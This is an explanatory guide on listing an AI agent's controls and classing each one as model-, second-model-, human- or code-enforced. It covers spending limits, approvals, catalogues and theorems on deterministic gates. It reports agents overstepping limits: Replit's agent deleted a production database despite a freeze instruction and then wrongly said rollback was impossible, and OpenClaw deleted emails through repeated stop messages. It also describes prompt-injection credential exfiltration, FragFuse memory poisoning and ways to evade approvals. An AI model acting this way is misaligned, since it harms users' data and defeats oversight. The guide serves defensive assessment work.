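# How to list an AI agent's controls and assess how far they depend on its model

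## What does it mean for a control to depend on the model?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions such as sending email, changing records, running commands and spending money. Organisations that run agents use controls, which are measures to prevent, detect or correct unwanted actions or outcomes. Examples include spending limits, access rules, approval steps and logs. Some controls work only if the model follows its instructions, while others rely on ordinary software, a second model or a person. This difference matters more as agents get wider access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's developers now routinely give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

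### From a message to an effect

In this example, a company's support staff use an agent to tidy customer records. An employee types a request to merge the two entries for Ana Ruiz and remove the duplicate. The message goes to the harness, the software around the model. The harness combines the message with a system prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. This combined text is called the context, and the harness sends it to the model, which usually runs on the servers of the provider, the company that supplies the model. The company that runs the agent is the deployer, and it is responsible for what the agent does.

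The model returns text that may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as "delete record 4471". At this point the record is still intact. The harness reads the call and runs the matching code, which contacts the customer database with a credential that identifies the caller and carries certain rights. The database checks those rights and deletes the record. The harness then adds the database's reply to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of another tool call.

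The model produces only text. Other software then makes every change to the outside world, and a check can be built into that software. Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can process at once. Emails, files and tool results take up room in this window alongside the instructions.

### An instruction and a credential

Suppose the deployer wants the agent never to delete a customer record. The deployer can write that rule into the system prompt, or issue the agent a credential that lets it read and update records but not delete them.

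With the sentence in the prompt, the model will usually produce no delete call, but if it does produce one, the harness passes it on and the database carries it out. The sentence is a model-enforced control, because it holds only if the agent's own model behaves as instructed or trained. The restricted credential is a code-enforced control, because the database returns a permission error every time the model produces a delete call.

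Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the first method "Pretty Please" enforcement. She considers it soft because it relies on a model whose output varies and carries no guarantee, and considers access control hard because fixed rules decide each request. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own engineering between prompts, classifiers and training, which shape what an agent tends to do, and limits on the agent's environment, which set what it can reach.

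Instructions are still useful, partly because some requirements have no hard form. Baracaldo's example is a rule against sycophancy, which at present can only be enforced softly. Models have also become good at keeping to their instructions under pressure. On a benchmark of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads), Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts in which the attacker adapts. Those are strong results, but even rare failures become likely over enough attempts. If a control fails once in a thousand attempts and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999^1000), and a single failure can be enough to cause a deletion that nobody can undo.

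Even if the credential blocks deletion, an agent that may update a record can overwrite every field with blanks, which to the customer looks the same as deletion. The agent can also get around the restriction if it finds a more powerful key in a configuration file. Enforcing a rule in code removes the dependence on the model's good behaviour at one point, but someone still has to check whether the rule covers the harm and whether the agent can get around it.

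### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, had spent nine days using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts. According to a Fast Company report, which the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces in part, the app, the database and the agent were all part of Replit's platform. Lemkin told the agent to "freeze" the code, but when he came back to the project, the records were gone.

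Lemkin made the loss public on 18 July. By the agent's count, which Tom's Hardware reported, the database had held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin also posted screenshots of the agent's replies. In the replies quoted by SFist (2025), the agent called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment", wrote that it had "panicked", and acknowledged a directive to show all proposed changes before making them.

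It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to his post in LatestLY. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, already described a rollback that included database changes. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while Fast Company credits Replit. Since the data was recovered, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI-generated text, is wrong to report "permanent data loss".

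Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working in development (the workspace for unfinished changes) had deleted data from production (the live database). He called this "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback and built a planning-only mode that lets users talk to the agent without risk to live code.

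The deletion and the recovery are therefore well documented. The evidence for the freeze instruction is Lemkin's account and his screenshots, and Masad did not dispute it. The cause of the deletion is less certain. "Panicked" is the agent's word, and a model explaining an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text in its context, without reliable access to what produced the action. This agent had also just been wrong about the rollback.

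Baracaldo attributes the deletion to a soft policy used where access control was needed. She offers no inside evidence about Replit's systems, but Replit's fix supports her explanation. Replit separated the development and live databases rather than leaving them connected and rewording the agent's instructions. This suggests that a development agent could previously reach live data by a route on which the instruction was the only safeguard.

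### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini and had used it on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble. Then she used it on her real inbox, asking what it would archive or delete and telling it "don't action until I tell you to".

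The agent began deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots, which show terminal commands with comments such as "Nuclear option" and "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 PM Yue asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

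Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the harness replaces older turns with a summary and keeps recent messages intact. Her explanation is plausible, since a summary can drop an instruction typed early in a chat.

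Nobody has confirmed it, though. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an unsigned write-up, notes that the public record contains no session logs, full prompt or vendor postmortem. Yue had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but she wondered whether she had missed one, in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Later retellings leave out this doubt. For example, TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an employee of the agent vendor Kore.ai, presents the forgotten instruction as settled fact.

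The agent's later claim to remember Yue's instruction is weak evidence for or against the compaction story. When she asked afterwards whether it remembered, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to the transcript in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question restated the instruction in full, so the model could read it again when it answered.

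The failed stop messages have a better-documented explanation in ordinary code. OpenClaw's harness had a stop control that did not involve the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the harness compared each incoming message with "/stop" and six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt), and halted the run only if the whole message matched. None of Yue's three messages did. The change added "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw", and the list OpenClaw released also included "do not do that". Neither text mentions Yue, so the connection is an inference, but the released list contains all three of her phrases. If she was running the earlier code, sending only the word "stop" from her phone would have triggered the control.

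"Confirm before acting" was a model-enforced control, even though a person made the decision, because Yue could decide only if the model first stopped and asked her. OpenClaw also offers an approval step that its software enforces. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command from a sandboxed agent runs on the host machine only if a policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where the operator requires approval, the user approves it. By May 2026, OpenClaw's documented default for single-operator setups was to run commands on the host without asking for approval. Yue's own settings are not public. OpenClaw's *Agents*, a change that shipped at about the start of February, describes the safety guardrails in the system prompt as "advisory" and points users to tool policy, approvals and sandboxing for enforcement.

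A simpler safeguard was available for this task. Yue wanted suggestions, and an agent can make suggestions with a credential that only reads mail.

### Three ways to lose a model-enforced control

In both incidents the model was running and available, but it produced the wrong actions. An outsider can cause the same result. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, namely a block on the outgoing request and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach. A control written as an instruction in the prompt fails the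 same way whether the model errs by itself or an attacker misleads it.

A control can also stop working when the model changes, even if the system prompt stays the same word for word. The provider may point a model's name at a newer version, or the deployer may upgrade. Anthropic finds that less capable models more often misread a situation and make obvious errors, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An upgrade can therefore replace one kind of failure with another, and the deployer can only find out by testing again.

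Finally, the provider can withdraw the model, as happened in the suspension of June 2026. This can weaken controls because the work tends to carry on without the model. A harness may switch to a substitute. OpenClaw, for example, lets operators configure a chain of fallback models for runs whose first choice is unavailable. The instructions in the prompt then depend on a model that may never have been tested with them. If staff and scripts take over the task instead, any checks the model did along the way, such as flagging odd refunds, stop without an error message. A second model that reviews the agent's actions can also become unavailable on the same day if it comes from the same provider.

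Three tests correspond to these losses. They were devised for this reference and are not an industry standard. The worst-output test checks whether a control still holds if the model proposes the most harmful actions its tools allow. The replacement test checks whether someone must retest the control when another model version replaces the current one. The removal test identifies which controls remain when the provider's model and services are unavailable.

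The instruction never to delete a customer record fails the first test, must be retested under the second and disappears under the third. The restricted credential does better on all three, as long as the agent has no other credential for the same records and can't do the same damage by updating them.

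## How do you list every control in a deployed agent?

An assessor can run these tests only on controls that someone has written down. An agent's controls are usually spread across several places, such as a system prompt, a database's permission table, a settings page on the provider's website and a legal department policy that predates the agent. The control register lists them together, with the purpose, owner, enforcer and evidence for each. To build it, an assessor decides what counts as part of the system, searches for controls from three directions, compares the results and writes an entry for each control.

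### Fixing the boundary

"The support agent" is too vague to assess. Before looking for controls, the assessor writes down:

- the agent, with its purpose, its harness and the configuration now running in production
- the model, under the exact name that the harness sends to the provider, plus any fallback model and any second model that filters or summarises text
- the tools, including tools that other companies run
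- the data the agent can read or change, including stored memory and any documents it retrieves
- the accounts, meaning every credential the tools use and the rights each one carries

Accounts take the most care to list. OWASP's *General controls*, part of a security foundation's guide to AI, advises running an agent's actions with the rights of the user it serves. This is sound advice, but it means the same agent can access more when a manager uses it than when a trainee does, so the assessor has to list the rights of each role.

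If the agent calls another company's agent, the assessor either includes that agent or marks the call as the edge of the system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together national cyber agencies, recommends recording how data flows between a system's components, including any outside services.

The boundary also needs a date, because prompts and tools change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording a hash of the system prompt each time it loads. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different hash. If the hash in production differs from the one in the register, the prompt has changed since the assessment.

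### Searching from three directions

The assessor starts with the laws, contracts, internal policies and risk assessment that create obligations. For each obligation, the assessor writes down the required outcome and identifies the person or mechanism that should produce it. Published catalogues can suggest controls that the company's own documents leave out. For example, *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, published by the AI assessment company LatticeFlow AI, reproduces a framework for agents from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, with 46 risks and 108 controls. One control often addresses several risks. The framework lists human approval for high-impact actions under untrusted models, poor alignment and weak capability, so the assessor records it once and attaches all three risks.

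No single catalogue is enough to list every control. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) compares the 247 control objectives of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, with AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of the objectives, partly covers 73 and omits 104. Bregkou attributes 97 of the omissions to a deliberate choice to leave areas such as physical security and business continuity to other standards. A company that used only AIUC-1 to list its controls could overlook its backups, and at Replit a rollback recovered Lemkin's data.

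Next, the assessor goes through the files and settings that make up the agent and marks everything that restricts, checks, records or reverses an action. In the system prompt, these are sentences such as "never delete a record". Tool descriptions can contain further rules, such as "use only on duplicates", and the assessor reads the tool's code to see whether it checks the same thing. The assessor then looks at the permissions on each account, the rules in any gateway (software that relays traffic to models or tools), the classifiers that screen text, the approval steps, and provider settings such as spending caps and data retention.

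*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the common mechanisms into prompting, access control, guardrails, content filtering and human approval. The assessor can use these categories to check the search for gaps. The paper also argues that human approval is an action that another mechanism triggers, not a mechanism in its own right. An assessor who finds an approval step should therefore keep looking for whatever makes the agent stop and ask, which in Summer Yue's case was the model.

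Finally, the assessor reads logs of real runs and looks for each point where something blocked, changed or delayed an action, or sent it to a person. For example, the database may have returned a permission error, a classifier may have flagged the text, the model may have asked a question, or an employee may have undone the change. Tracing each cause can reveal a control that is missing from both the policies and the settings. This only works if the logs include failed attempts, because a log of completed actions leaves out the actions that a control blocked. OWASP recommends logging every attempted tool call, including rejected ones.

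Even good logs omit controls that no run has triggered. If the agent has never spent more than £200, a £10,000 spending limit won't appear in them, and the assessor has to trigger it in a test environment. Some human checks aren't logged either, such as a team leader's morning skim of the previous day's merges, so it's worth asking the staff who work with the agent about them.

Auditors already cross-check other inventories in this way. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to compare a provider's inventory of models with its training logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. Someone who checks a list only against documents from the people who compiled it will probably miss whatever they left out.

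### Comparing the results

Suppose the assessor has finished all three searches for the customer-records agent. The data-protection policy requires a weekly review of the agent's merges, but the assessor finds no reports, no calendar entry and no sign that anyone has opened the review page. The team may have planned this control and never built it, or it may have belonged to an older system. The assessor keeps it in the register and marks it as not operating, because deleting the entry would hide an obligation that the company isn't meeting.

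The logs also show that the agent stops and asks a question whenever two records have different dates of birth, which no document mentions. If the merge tool's code compares the dates, this is a code-enforced control that nobody recorded, and a developer could remove it while tidying the code without knowing that anyone relied on it. If neither the code nor the prompt covers dates of birth, the habit probably comes from the model's training. In that case nobody at the company chose it, and nobody may notice if the next version of the model lacks it. The assessor records the habit with the model version and asks the owner whether the company relies on it.

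A control can also appear in both the policy and the settings but never in the logs. It may not have been triggered in any run, the logs may not capture it, or the agent may get the same result by a route that avoids it. The assessor can attempt an action that should trigger the control and see what happens.

Sometimes the searches turn up different versions of the same rule. The policy might cap refunds at £100 while the payment system allows £1,000. The assessor enters £1,000, because the payment system enforces that limit, and notes the discrepancy for the owner to fix.

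### Writing an entry

Each entry has nine fields. In the fictional example below, company policy requires human approval for deletions, and the agent's credential lets it delete records. In the model field, a snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version.

| Field | Weak entry | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome protected | Safe deletion | No customer record disappears unless a member of staff has agreed to it |
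| Exact rule | Human approval required | System prompt, line 12: "Before deleting a record, show it to the user and wait for a yes" |
| Place of enforcement | (blank) | The model's context; neither the harness nor the database checks for the yes |
| Enforcer | Support staff | The agent's own model; staff decide only if the model asks them |
| Model and version relied on | (blank) | The harness requests an alias, which pointed to the provider's August snapshot on the test date |
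| Owner | IT | Head of customer records, by name |
| Behaviour on failure | (blank) | The database deletes the record; staff can restore it from the nightly backup, without that day's changes |
| Evidence | Policy document | Logs of 60 deletions in September; the model asked first in 58 |
| Date last tested | Ongoing | 22 September 2026, on ten test records |

The search of the artefacts found only a sentence in a prompt to enforce this control, and the logs contained two deletions for which the model never requested approval. The weak entry would still reassure most readers, because it describes a decision by staff. Correcting the enforcer in that entry means the company has to test how often the model fails to request approval, as well as how carefully staff read the requests.

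The outcome and the rule have separate fields because an agent can follow a rule without achieving the intended outcome, as when it blanks out a record that it isn't allowed to delete.

The "behaviour on failure" field covers what happens when the enforcer makes the wrong decision and when it is unavailable. A policy engine, for example, is software that decides whether each action may go ahead. OWASP recommends blocking the action if the engine is unreachable, and notes that the operator has to make this choice explicitly. If the field is blank, often nobody has made that choice.

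The evidence field should show what kind of evidence the company has. A policy document is evidence of an intention, a configuration file is evidence that a rule exists, and logs are evidence of how the rule works in ordinary use. A test can cover situations that ordinary use hasn't produced. All of this evidence gets weaker once someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools, so the entry needs a date.

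Each entry should cover one point of enforcement. The nightly backup gets its own entry, and so does the approval step if the company later builds one into the harness. Combining them in a single entry called "deletion safeguards" would make it hard to see which one had failed.

A finished register also shows where the agent is weak. OWASP advises organisations to minimise access to technical details that could help an attacker, so the company should limit who can read the register and keep passwords and keys out of it.

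### What the published catalogues record

None of the five main published catalogues has a field for what enforces each control. The five are the CSA, OWASP and GovTech lists, Google's *Controls*, and a list for multi-agent systems from FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial services.

| Catalogue | Contents | Fields for each control | Clues about the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, AI Controls Matrix | 247 control objectives in 18 domains | Type, ownership, relevance, lifecycle stage, threats | None in the fields |
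| Google | 24 controls | Who can implement it, risks | None in the fields |
| FINOS | 23 controls | Preventive or detective, threats, guidelines, assessment requirements | Some objectives name a place of enforcement, such as the runtime |
| OWASP | General controls on governance, data and unwanted behaviour | Category, such as governance or runtime | The text separates controls inside the model from those outside it |
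| GovTech, in LatticeFlow AI's copy | 46 risks and 108 controls | Related risks, guidance | Some guidance mentions the system prompt |

Some field names are misleading. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* explains that the matrix's "control type" field separates AI-specific controls from those that also apply to cloud computing. Its "ownership" field identifies which company in the supply chain is responsible. Google's "who can implement" field separates companies that create models from companies that use them. These fields identify an organisation or a subject area, and a company can be responsible for a control without knowing what enforces it.

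As a result, two companies can claim the same control but implement it very differently. For example, one of Google's controls is to ensure that users approve any action that alters their data. Both Yue's typed instruction to OpenClaw and an approval step in the harness could count towards this. GovTech's framework likewise uses the same format to list a clear definition of the agent's role in the system prompt and minimal token scopes, which limit what a credential can do.

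OWASP comes closest to making the distinction. It describes alignment, the training and instruction that shape a model's behaviour, as "a probabilistic, model-internal control" that needs external mechanisms beside it in high-risk uses. It also says that policies in system prompts "are not enforceable controls". In its audit guidelines, the CSA counts a model's refusals as the first line of enforcement for an agent's boundaries. The two positions are close, since calling refusals the first line implies that other controls back them up. A model's refusals belong in the register, with the model listed as their enforcer.

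A catalogue understandably has no field for the enforcer. It describes what a control should achieve in many different systems, but the enforcer depends on how each company built its own, so the deployer has to add that field.

AI bills of materials are another possible source. They extend software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software, to include models and data. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes SPDX 3.0, a format released in April 2024 that has a profile for a model's origin, architecture, training and risks. The G7's voluntary minimum elements include each model's name, version, producer and date of last update. An assessor can use this information to define the boundary and fill in the model field, but shouldn't treat the list of components as a list of controls.

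*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) goes further and includes fields for tool permissions, credential scope, approval gates and logs. Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents. By their count, it covers 14 of 16 important capabilities, while three earlier kinds of bill of materials cover between one and two. Since they chose the 16 themselves, the score mostly shows that the format includes what they wanted.

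Their comparison tool is more useful for keeping a register up to date. It correctly classified all 33 changes they made to the agents' records, such as removing an approval gate or switching off logging. However, it only compares declared versions of an agent, so it can't detect undeclared changes. The core fields also record whether an approval gate exists, but not whether the model or the harness imposes it.

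### Agents bought from a supplier

Unlike a company that builds its own agent, one that buys a finished agent often can't read the system prompt. It can still list what it controls itself: the accounts it connects, the rights it grants, the settings in the administrator's console, its own logs and the contract. For everything else, it depends on what the supplier discloses.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much suppliers disclose publicly. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that people can use without software engineering skills, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demos, with a cutoff date of 31 December 2025, and at least one other annotator reviewed each answer. The developers then had four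 weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Information was missing most often for enterprise agents (69 of 104 entries, or 66%), followed by browser agents (24 of 40, or 60%) and chat agents (42 of 96, or 44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

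These figures measure disclosure rather than safety. The researchers didn't test how the agents behave, and a supplier may have safeguards that it describes only to customers or doesn't disclose at all. The index also leaves out specialised agents, and some suppliers may have published more since the cutoff. Still, a deployer relying on public documents for one of these enterprise agents would, on average, have found no information for about two-thirds of the safety fields.

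HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues report that Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but that agents which start automatically can run without approval. Breeze also selects the model automatically, from OpenAI's models only. HubSpot reports that an outside firm did a penetration test, but gives no method or results. A customer could record and test the approval setting, but might have to leave the model version blank.

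The index also found that nearly all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The main exceptions come from Chinese developers, who run their own models and account for five of the 30 agents. A company that buys agents from five suppliers could therefore depend on one model provider for all of them. Recording each agent's model family reveals this dependence, even when the supplier won't disclose the model version.

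For each safeguard that a supplier advertises, the deployer should ask which model and version it relies on, what enforces it, what happens when it fails, how the supplier tested it and whether customers get notice of changes. The CSA's 320-question questionnaire suits supplier assessments, though the deployer may need to add the question about what enforces each safeguard. It's best to ask before signing, while the deployer can still get the answers written into the contract.

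If the supplier won't answer, the assessor shouldn't leave the field blank, because a blank could also mean nobody asked. Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found no public information, "None" when they confirmed something was absent, and "Not applicable" when the field didn't fit the agent. A deployer needs one more value, "Asked, not answered", with the date and the contact's name. The G7 guidance recommends marking a model's version as unknown if its producer doesn't provide one. Dutta and Moharir also accept unknown values, because they expect that a format that forced suppliers to reveal proprietary prompts would fail in practice.

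If the assessor doesn't know what enforces a safeguard, they should assume it depends on the model until there is evidence otherwise. The deployer can test the safeguard by asking the agent, in a test account, to do the forbidden thing. A refusal shows how the agent behaved that day, but not whether code or the model stopped the action. Where the outcome matters, the deployer should add a control that it runs itself, such as narrower permissions on the account it connects to the agent, and give that control its own entry in the register. The supplier's safeguard stays in the register, with a date for asking the supplier again what enforces it.

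## How do you tell what enforces each control?

The enforcer is often the hardest field in the register to fill in, because a control's name can be misleading. A model may make the decision that matters in a control called "human approval" or "policy engine", even though the first name suggests a person and the second suggests code. It helps to ignore the name and trace the forbidden action forward to whatever could stop it.

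### Four classes and the questions that assign them

| Class | What decides | Example in the customer-records agent | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-enforced | The agent's own model | "Never delete a record" in the system prompt | The model misreads, ignores or loses the instruction |
| Second-model | Another model, or a separate call to the same one | A classifier reads each proposed merge and blocks suspicious ones | The classifier misjudges the merge |
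| Human-enforced | A person | The harness holds each deletion until a member of staff agrees | The person agrees without reading |
| Code-enforced | Ordinary software or configuration | The agent's credential carries no right to delete | The rule misses the harm, or the agent has another route |

Four questions, asked in this order, assign a control to a class:

1. If the agent's model proposes the forbidden action, does anything else have to agree before the action takes effect? If not, the control is model-enforced.
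2. Does that check run only when the agent's model asks for it? If so, the control is still model-enforced.
3. What makes the decision once the check runs? A person makes it human-enforced, another model makes it second-model, and ordinary software makes it code-enforced.
4. Did a model write anything that the decision relies on, such as a summary, a risk label or the rule itself? The class stays the same, but the register should record the dependence.

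The order of the questions matters because an assessor who starts with the third will find a person behind every approval step. In the register's deletion example, staff decide only if the model asks them, so the control is classed as model-enforced at the second question. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* makes the same distinction between voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the check and can skip it, and enforced compliance, where every action must go through the check before it runs.

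For controls that detect or repair damage, the first two questions become whether the control works if the agent's model does nothing to help it. For example, a log is code-enforced if the harness writes it, but an agent's log of its own work is model-enforced, even if it looks official.

Some products combine several classes. One is Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, and a classifier decides on almost everything else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and asks the user to decide. The register needs separate entries for the fixed rules, the classifier and the user's decision, because each can fail without the others.

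### Working the worst-output test

Because the worst-output test assumes that the model proposes the most harmful actions its tools allow, a model-enforced control fails it automatically.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) start from the same assumption and explain when a control still holds under it. They describe a "Command Gate" between the model and its tools. The model proposes an action from a fixed list. A policy checker then computes σ(a, params, ctx), which returns "allow" or "deny" based on the action (*a*), its inputs (*params*) and context such as the user's identity (*ctx*). If the result is "allow", trusted software turns the proposal into a tool call.

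Their theorem states that, if the checker is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can execute an action that is off the list or that σ denies. They name three conditions for a correct implementation:

- The checker is deterministic, so the same request in the same context always gets the same answer.
- Mediation is complete, meaning that every action passes through the gate.
- No language model takes part in the decision, so persuasive text can't change it.

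The theorem follows almost directly from these assumptions. If every action has to pass a gate that never lets a forbidden action through, then no forbidden action gets through. The theorem is useful in practice as a checklist. Bhattarai and Vu also name the components that someone has to trust, including the parser, the policy engine and the adapters that make the tool calls. They report no experiment but propose success criteria, such as zero forbidden actions executed on prompt-injection benchmarks.

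Suppose the support agent also has a refund tool. Company policy is that no customer receives more than £100 without a manager's agreement, and the tool's code rejects any refund above £100. The assessor writes down the outcome to protect, lists the most harmful calls the tools accept, however unlikely the model is to make them, and sends each call by hand in a test environment, using the agent's credential. If the assessor asked the model to make the calls instead, a refusal would leave the code untested.

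| Call | What the code does | Is the outcome protected? |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of £5,000 | Rejects it | Yes |
| One refund of £5,000 with the note "manager approved" | Rejects it, because the code ignores the note | Yes |
| Fifty refunds of £100 to one customer | Pays all fifty | No, the customer receives £5,000 |
| One payment of £5,000 through a general payments tool | Pays it, because that tool has no limit | No |

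The last row breaks the complete-mediation condition, since the payment never reaches the check. In the third row, every condition holds, but the money still goes out because the rule covers only single refunds, while the policy covers their total. To enforce the policy, the checker would need a record of earlier refunds. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* finds the same weakness in ordinary access control, which checks the agent and the type of action but usually not what the agent did before. For example, a database read and an outgoing email may each be acceptable but together leak data.

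The register should therefore describe this control as "no single refund above £100 through the refund tool". The control is code-enforced, but it protects less than its owner probably thinks.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for desktop work. A network filter let the agent contact only approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. A third party showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The filter had applied its rule correctly. Anthropic then changed the filter to reject any request to the service that lacked the session's own token.

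### What the guarantee leaves out

Bhattarai and Vu call their result "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM". The model may keep proposing forbidden actions and may do harm through permitted ones. For example, an agent permitted to send email can still send a cruel or false one.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) counted the violations that Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted separately from those that took effect. When the tasks were made more complex, the attempt rate was 82% and the effect rate was 41%, so the environment stopped about half of what the model tried. Counting only the violations that took effect would make the model seem much safer than it was. If the deployer later added a tool without the same checks, more of those attempts could succeed.

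Second-model and human-enforced controls can't qualify for the guarantee, because their decisions can vary and persuasion can change them. Bhattarai and Vu argue in another theorem that if a system uses only the content of text to separate trusted instructions from untrusted material, some text will have a nonzero chance of fooling it. This applies to a guardian model that reads the same mixture of text as the agent. Their proof is a sketch and doesn't estimate how often the guardian would fail.

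Attackers can find text that fools a guard model. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless material in the agent's long-term memory. It got past all three model-based guard systems its developers tested. So if a second model or a person enforces a control, the result of the worst-output test should be a miss rate, preferably measured on cases designed to fool that model or person.

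### How other schemes sort the same controls

Baracaldo sorts policies by three dimensions. The first is whether the policy's definition is strict, such as "remove social security numbers", or fuzzy, such as "prevent hateful speech". The second is whether enforcement is hard, as with the restricted credential, or soft, as with the instruction in the prompt. The third is where in the stack the policy is enforced, such as in the model itself or on the server that runs a tool.

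Her main concern is whether the enforcement suits the rule's definition. Strict rules suit hard enforcement, while fuzzy ones, such as her rule against sycophancy, have to rely on soft enforcement. Her "Pretty Please" category covers mismatches where code could enforce a rule but the deployer only asks the model to follow it. She suggests that this method is popular because anyone can easily write a prompt for any policy. She also describes a middle region in which software breaks a task into small steps, checks the model's work on each and repeats the steps that fail.

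Where a control sits in the stack matters for defence in depth, which means layering controls so that one catches what another misses. Baracaldo compares a language model to a donut, whose hole is its security gap. Better training shrinks the hole, but the model is still one layer. By this reasoning, six safety instructions in one system prompt are a single layer of defence, even though they may need six entries in the register.

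Anthropic sorts defences by the component they protect: the environment the agent runs in, the model, and the external content the agent can reach. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* sorts them by mechanism. The two schemes classify five common controls as follows.

| Control | Class | Baracaldo | Anthropic | *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never delete a record" in the system prompt | Model-enforced | Strict definition, soft enforcement: "Pretty Please" | Model | Prompting |
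| Classifier that screens tool calls | Second-model | Soft enforcement | Model | Guardrail or content filter |
| Approval step in the harness | Human-enforced | No clear place | Human supervision, separate from the three components | Human approval, which another mechanism triggers |
| Block on outgoing network traffic | Code-enforced | Hard enforcement | Environment | Access control |
| Credential without the right to delete | Code-enforced | Hard enforcement | External content, through tool permissions | Access control |

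Baracaldo's dimensions help a deployer decide whether the enforcement fits the rule, which the four classes don't cover. But her "soft" category and Anthropic's "model" component both group the agent's model with any second model that checks it. The worst-output test has to treat them separately, because a classifier, unlike a sentence in the prompt, can still block a harmful call after the agent's model has proposed it.

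### Hidden dependence on the model

A control that reaches the third question and is classified as human-enforced or code-enforced can still rely on something the agent's model wrote. To find these cases, the assessor lists every input to the control's decision and traces where each one came from.

An approval depends on the model if the agent must choose to request it. Less obviously, it also depends on the model if the harness requires approval for every "high-risk" action but lets the agent label the risk. Code enforces the approval and a person gives it, but the model can avoid both by labeling the action "low". Sandboxes, which confine a program to a limited part of the computer, can have a similar weakness. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that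 process to run a command without the sandbox.

**Summaries for reviewers.** Suppose a staff member approves "Merge the two entries for Ana Ruiz", but the underlying call merges 40 records. The reviewer made a sensible decision based on an inaccurate description. The assessor should check whether the text on the approval screen comes from the model or from the call itself. The raw call is more accurate, but many reviewers can't read it. For example, Anthropic doesn't expect users of Cowork, who are often not programmers, to judge shell commands. For a common action, ordinary code can turn the call's inputs into a readable sentence, such as "Merge 40 records".

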